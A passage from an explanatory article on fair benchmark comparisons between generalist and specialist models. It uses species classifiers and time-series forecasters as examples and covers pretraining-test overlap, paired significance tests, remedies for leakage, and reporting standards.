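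Both models should therefore choose from the same list. For a test of practical use, the list should come from a source the user would already have, such as a regional checklist. A list compiled from the test labels limits the models' choices to species that appear in the test. If the user's photographs may include species outside the list, the tester should also measure how often each model confidently misidentifies those species.

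The choice of class names can also change the result. BioCLIP's zero-shot lead over CLIP on Rare Species disappeared when both models received only common names. A fair comparison of generalisation gives both models the same names. When the goal is practical use, each model can have the names that work best for it, as long as the tester chooses them using validation images instead of the test set.

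One model may also receive information that the other doesn't. In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this on 42 forecasting tasks with additional data such as prices or weather. Their skill score is the percentage by which a model's error is lower than that of a simple forecast that repeats the values from the last season. Chronos-2 scored 47.0% with the additional data and 40.9% without it. Dates and locations could help a species classifier in the same way. If only the specialist receives them, its lead may have little to do with how well it recognises animals.

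A difference in model size makes it harder to say why one model did better, as in the comparison of SigLIP with the smaller BioCLIP. But the difference is fair in a test of practical use if both models run on the user's equipment.

### When removing the overlap reverses the ranking

Suppose a tester gives a generalist and a specialist the same 1,000 photographs, and a search finds that 100 of them have copies in the generalist's pretraining data. The specialist has seen none of the photographs. These are the invented results:

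| Photographs | Number | Generalist right | Specialist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a copy in the generalist's data | 100 | 95 (95.0%) | 80 (80.0%) |
| Clean | 900 | 705 (78.3%) | 710 (78.9%) |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80.0%) | 790 (79.0%) |

The generalist leads by ten images overall, but the specialist leads by five on the clean images. By the inflation identity, the overlap raises the generalist's score by 1.7 points and the specialist's by 0.1. The specialist did about equally well on the copied and clean images, so the copied ones don't seem to be much easier. Exposure therefore probably explains most of the generalist's 15-image lead on the copied images.

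It would still be a mistake to announce that the specialist is better. Both models took the same test, so whether a lead of five means anything depends on the images where only one of them was right. If the specialist alone was right on $b$ images and the generalist alone on $c$, then

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

is roughly the lead in standard errors. The table shows that $b-c=5$, but not how large $b$ and $c$ are. If they were 65 and 60, then $z$ would be 0.45, and an exact test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss, would give a p-value of about 0.7. The specialist's lead would be 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 3.0.

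Even in the case most favourable to the specialist, the difference would not be significant at the usual 5% level. If the specialist was right on five images that the generalist got wrong, and the models were both right or both wrong on every other image, the p-value would be 0.0625. With disagreements as frequent as in the 65-and-60 case, a tester would need about 35,000 clean images for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and more if many of the photographs came from the same few cameras.

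The generalist's lead of 15 on the copied images is much clearer. The p-value there would be at most about 0.004 for any split of the disagreements consistent with the two models' scores. But its lead of ten on the full test is not clear, because most of the disagreements are on the clean images. If the generalist alone got 17 copied images right and the specialist alone got two, the p-value for the full test would be about 0.45. The data therefore show that the generalist did better on photographs it had seen, but not which model is better on new ones.

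Shchur and colleagues apply the same caution to whole benchmarks. They resampled their 100 tasks with replacement 1,000 times, recalculating the comparison between each pair of models each time. The forecasting model TiRex beat a randomly chosen rival on 83.3% of tasks, and TimesFM-2.5 did so on 79.6%. But in the direct comparison between them, a different mix of tasks could have put either one ahead.

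### How exposure has distorted forecasting comparisons

Forecasting researchers have studied the overlap between pretraining and test data closely because they reuse a fairly small number of public datasets. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced the data behind 22 generalist forecasting models. Of the 401 datasets it identified, only 6%, or about 24, had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. Lag-Llama and Timer, for example, were pretrained on the Australian Electricity Demand dataset, while Chronos and TimesFM were tested on it zero-shot.

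Dataset names do not reliably show whether datasets overlap. Different collections list the same electricity readings as "Electricity", "ECL" and "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014". Conversely, two collections each contain a dataset of car rides from 2015 and cite the same source, but one covers Uber and the other Lyft. Meyer and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the values themselves and allowing for changes of scale or sampling rate.

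They also reanalysed an early version of *TSFM-Bench*, in which three test datasets had appeared in the pretraining data of TimesFM, UniTS and TTM. They report that, on those datasets, exposure led to a mean squared error "47% - 184% lower" than that of the best unexposed model. On the other datasets, the best model led by only 0.3% to 14%.

The first range can't be right as written, because an error can't fall by more than 100%. The likely explanation is that Meyer and colleagues divided the difference by the exposed model's smaller error:

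$$u=\frac{E_{\text{unexposed}}-E_{\text{exposed}}}{E_{\text{exposed}}}$$

The usual calculation divides by the unexposed model's error, which gives a reduction of $u/(1+u)$. On that reading, "47% - 184% lower" means the exposed models' errors were 32% to 65% lower.

The paper gives no formula and doesn't name the three datasets, so this can only be checked in part. Electricity and Traffic are two likely candidates. Li and colleagues report these average errors for TimesFM and for ROSE, the best of the models that the reanalysis doesn't list as exposed:

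| Dataset | TimesFM | ROSE | ROSE's error is higher by | TimesFM's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.154 | 0.234 | 52% | 34% |
| Traffic | 0.370 | 0.588 | 59% | 37% |

Both results fit the corrected range, but neither gives 47% or 184%. Those figures may come from the third dataset or from particular forecast lengths. The range for clean datasets is also hard to reproduce. Its lower end matches ETTm2, where the two best errors were 0.298 and 0.299. But on ETTm1, apparently one of the clean datasets, TimesFM's error was 17% below the next best. The contrast is probably real but smaller than the published percentages suggest.

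Exposure during pretraining is a more likely explanation for TimesFM's large leads than a general strength on series with strong repeating patterns, such as electricity use and traffic. Li and colleagues measured similarly strong seasonality in the Solar dataset, but TimesFM's error there was only 3% below ROSE's. This is a rough check, because it relies on one dataset.

Training on 5% of each dataset's training data cut ROSE's error to 0.174 on Electricity and 0.417 on Traffic, closing about three quarters of its gap with TimesFM on each. DLinear, a simple specialist trained only on that 5%, reached 0.168 on Electricity. A generalist's large zero-shot lead may therefore be little help in choosing a model for someone who has some data of their own.

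#### The same model with and without the leak

Comparing two versions of one model gives more direct evidence. Aksu and colleagues built a pretraining collection of about 230 billion data points that excluded their test datasets, and retrained the generalist model Moirai on it. They compared this version with the original, whose pretraining data included some of the test data.

On five-minute traffic readings from Seattle, the large version of the original model had an average percentage error of 0.33 on medium-length forecasts, compared with 0.85 for the clean one. For the small version, the errors were 0.75 and 0.77, so the larger model apparently gained much more from exposure. But on a taxi dataset, the large original model did worse than the clean one on medium-length forecasts (0.71 against 0.60).

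From these results, Meyer and colleagues calculate average gains of 8, 15 and 29 percentage points for short, medium and long forecasts. Their table repeats a run of figures under two datasets, so these averages need checking. The broader pattern agrees with the original paper, which found that leakage usually helped, and helped more on longer forecasts.

#### Exposure through related series

A generalist can also gain from data that is related to the test data but not part of it. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz, who forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro with models that were not trained on any metro data. The average error was 248 when the training data for buses, trains and roads extended into the test period, and 439 when it stopped before the test period began.

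That was close to an ideal case for leakage, because almost all the training series moved together. Meyer and colleagues therefore ran a test with a smaller share of related data. They trained small models on 484 series, seven of which were other major stock indices, including the Dow Jones, and forecast the S&P 500 during the 2020 crash. Up to the start of May, models whose stock data ran through 2020 had an average error of 190, compared with 217 for models whose stock data ended in 2019. The models with the 2020 data did better in eight of ten runs, and the difference in average error is about 2.6 standard errors. This is fairly good evidence of an effect, but not strong enough to be called "unambiguous", as Meyer and colleagues describe it.

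A specialist whose training data stop in December can be at a disadvantage against a generalist trained on related data from the following year. Something similar might happen with camera traps if the generalist's training data included images from other cameras in the same reserve during the test period, since those cameras could have photographed the same animals.

### Remedies and what they cost

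Retraining on a shared clean collection is the most thorough remedy, but few testers can do it for every model. Aksu and colleagues retrained only Moirai, because its developers had published the pretraining code. They used the released versions of TimesFM and Chronos, whose pretraining data partly overlapped with the test data. Moirai therefore gets no benefit from direct overlap in their main tables, but TimesFM and Chronos get some. A retrained model may also differ from the one people download, so its score is more useful to researchers than to someone choosing a product.

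For species recognition, training both models on a shared collection would also require starting weights that were not trained on the test images. Training from scratch would meet this requirement but could weaken both models. Another option is to match two training collections by their similarity to the test set, but this also requires retraining.

Shchur and colleagues chose a method that takes less work for *fev-bench*. Developers must report every task whose dataset their model was trained on. The benchmark replaces the model's scores on those tasks with the scores of Chronos-Bolt, an older generalist with no reported overlap. Every model therefore has a score on all 100 tasks, and developers can report an overlap without being disqualified.

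The substitution pulls a model's result towards that of Chronos-Bolt. The skill score averages errors as a geometric mean, so if a share $s$ of the tasks is replaced, the model's overall error relative to Chronos-Bolt is

$$R_{\text{reported}}=R_{\text{clean}}^{\,1-s}$$

where $R_{\text{clean}}$ is its relative error on the remaining tasks. Moirai-2.0, a newer version of Moirai, had 28% of its scores replaced. With that share, a model whose errors were 10% lower than Chronos-Bolt's on clean tasks would appear only 7.3% better overall, and one whose errors were 10% higher would appear only 7.1% worse. Reporting an overlap can therefore improve the position of a weak model.

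The method also depends on honest and complete reports. Shchur and colleagues consider this reliance unavoidable for a public benchmark, because nobody can yet detect such overlap reliably from the model alone. They don't count it as overlap when a model trains on the same data at another sampling rate, such as hourly instead of daily values. Meyer and colleagues argue that it should count, since both versions show the same rises and falls.

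Dropping leaked tasks for every model is simpler than substitution and scores them all on the same tasks. When Shchur and colleagues dropped ten tasks that at least one model had trained on, the ranking was the same as with substitution. They had to leave out Moirai-2.0 because its training data overlapped with too many tasks. The matching rankings don't show that the leaks were harmless, because both methods discard the leaked scores.

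The drawback of dropping overlapping data is that the test can shrink with each new model. Excluding every dataset that any of the 22 models in the forecasting review had trained on would leave only about 24 of the 401 datasets. A bird benchmark would also shrink as testers found copies of its photographs in more collections, and the remaining photographs might no longer have the original mix of species.

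New test data avoid both problems for a while. For *It's TIME*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built 98 forecasting tasks from 50 datasets new to benchmarking. Shchur and colleagues point out that later models may train on such data. Meyer and colleagues would require every test observation to be later than the newest training data of any model in the comparison. That would also rule out leakage through related series, but each new model would move the permitted dates forward, and testers would have to wait for the data.

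Reporting results by level of exposure lets a tester keep all the images. The tester could give separate scores for photographs with a copy in the pretraining data, new photographs from familiar cameras, new photographs of familiar species, and photographs of species that neither model has seen. Readers can then use the scores that fit their purpose. However, the tester has to search for overlap, and some groups are small, which makes their scores less certain. For a model whose training data are unpublished, such as OpenAI's CLIP, almost every photograph might have to go in a group labelled "unknown".

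Of these remedies, reporting results by exposure seems the best default for image benchmarks whose builders can search the pretraining data. It doesn't require retraining, and it lets readers see how much a ranking depends on the copied images. Retraining is worth the expense when the claim is about a training method.

### When broad exposure is a real advantage

Removing test items that overlap with a broadly pretrained model's training data can make the test less relevant to the model's users. Someone who photographs robins and blackbirds in a British garden benefits from a model trained on thousands of photos of both species. A test restricted to species absent from the training data would exclude this advantage and measure an ability the user rarely needs.

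Seeing a species in pretraining is different from seeing the test photographs. What a model has learned about robins can help it identify robins in new photographs, but remembering the caption of an old photograph usually can't. For someone sorting an archive that is already online, a remembered caption could be as useful as real recognition. Most users will have new photographs, so their test should exclude copies of pretraining photographs but keep species the model has seen, in realistic proportions.

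If $w_e$ is the share of a user's future images at exposure level $e$, and $A_e$ is a model's accuracy at that level, the accuracy that the user can expect is

$$A_{\text{use}}=\sum_e w_e A_e$$

Suppose a generalist scores 90% on common species and 50% on rare ones, while a specialist scores 85% and 65%. If 95% of a user's images show common species, the generalist is more accurate, by 88% to 84%. If only 60% do, the specialist leads by 77% to 74%. The two are equally accurate when 75% of the images show common species. A single benchmark score doesn't show this because it depends on the benchmark's own mix of species.

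Forecasting benchmarks that combine many fields have the same problem. *Time-Series Foundation Models Require Explicit Domain-Level Benchmarks* (2026), a position paper, argues that pooled results can obscure performance in areas such as healthcare or retail. Aksu and colleagues' results support this. On data about nature, the large clean version of Moirai had a slightly lower error than the specialist PatchTST (0.378 against 0.404, on a scale where the simple seasonal forecast scores 1). On data from websites and cloud computing, PatchTST had a clearly lower error (0.518 against 0.742).

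Newer generalists compare better with specialists than earlier ones did. In Aksu et al. (2024), PatchTST had a better average rank than the large Moirai on medium and long forecasts. In *fev-bench*, all the generalists in the main results beat TFT, the best specialist. TFT had a skill score of 32.2%, while Chronos-2 scored 47.3% with a reported overlap of zero between its training data and the test data. TFT also took about 829 seconds per 100 series, including training, while Chronos-2 took less than one second. These results strongly favor the generalist for users with similar tasks, though some caution is appropriate because several of the benchmark's builders also developed Chronos-2.

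#### Evidence from ecology

For species and other wildlife tasks, the better way to use a general model seems to depend on how many labelled photographs the user has. *Mind the Gap* (Stevens, Rayeed and Kline, 2025) compared two methods on NeWT's 164 yes-or-no tasks. The first gave a multimodal language model, such as Gemini Flash 2.0 or Qwen2.5-VL, the labelled photographs as examples in its prompt. The second trained a small classifier for each task on embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP or DINOv2.

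The language models improved quickly with the first one to three examples but levelled off after 10 to 30. The small classifiers need at least one example of each class, but they outperformed the language models with ten or more labelled pictures and kept improving up to the full training sets of 200 to 400. For SigLIP, a tenfold increase in labelled pictures helped more than a tenfold increase in computation per image. A few hours of labelling may therefore help an ecologist more than a larger model would.

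Both methods started from broadly pretrained models, so the comparison didn't test a generalist against a model pretrained on species. It suggests that a user can combine the two approaches by training a small specialist on a generalist's embeddings. With 30 labelled pictures, DINOv2's embeddings did better than CLIP's and SigLIP's on identifying species and ages, but worse on behaviour and context. Stevens, Rayeed and Kline didn't separate the NeWT pictures by whether they appeared in the pretraining data, so part of any model's score could come from overlap. The language models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may make better use of many examples.

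On Rare Species, the ranking of SigLIP, a web-trained generalist, and the original BioCLIP, a biological specialist, depended on the type of test. SigLIP did better when the models had only the species' names, but BioCLIP did better when they had five labelled photographs of each species. Of the two, SigLIP would be the better choice for someone with only a list of names, and BioCLIP for someone who can supply a few pictures. BioCLIP 2 beat both in both tests, but its lead is better evidence of practical value than of generalisation.

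### What a published comparison should disclose

Readers can judge a comparison for their own purpose only if the paper reports these facts:

- **The question.** Whether the comparison is about practical use, the training method or generalisation, and what was unseen.
- **Training data.** The sources and latest date of everything each model learned from, including its starting weights, and whether either model used the benchmark's training split or images from the test cameras.
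- **Overlap.** How the testers searched for it, how many copies they confirmed, and which parts of the data they couldn't search.
- **Names and answers.** The exact class names, the list of possible answers for each model, and how the testers compiled that list.
- **Other information.** Any dates, locations or labelled examples that a model received.
- **Resources.** Model size, computing time, and the number of settings the testers tried for each model.
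- **Treatment of leaks.** Whether the testers retrained a model, replaced scores or dropped items, with the results before and after.
- **Scores.** The number of correct answers at each level of exposure, the number of images that only one model got right, and an error margin that allows for related images.

A report could present the scores from the invented example like this: "On 900 clean images, the specialist got 710 right and the generalist got 705 right. The specialist alone was right on 65 images and the generalist alone on 60, so the specialist led by 0.6 points (95% interval −1.9 to 3.0). On 100 images with copies in the generalist's pretraining data, the specialist got 80 right and the generalist got 95 right."
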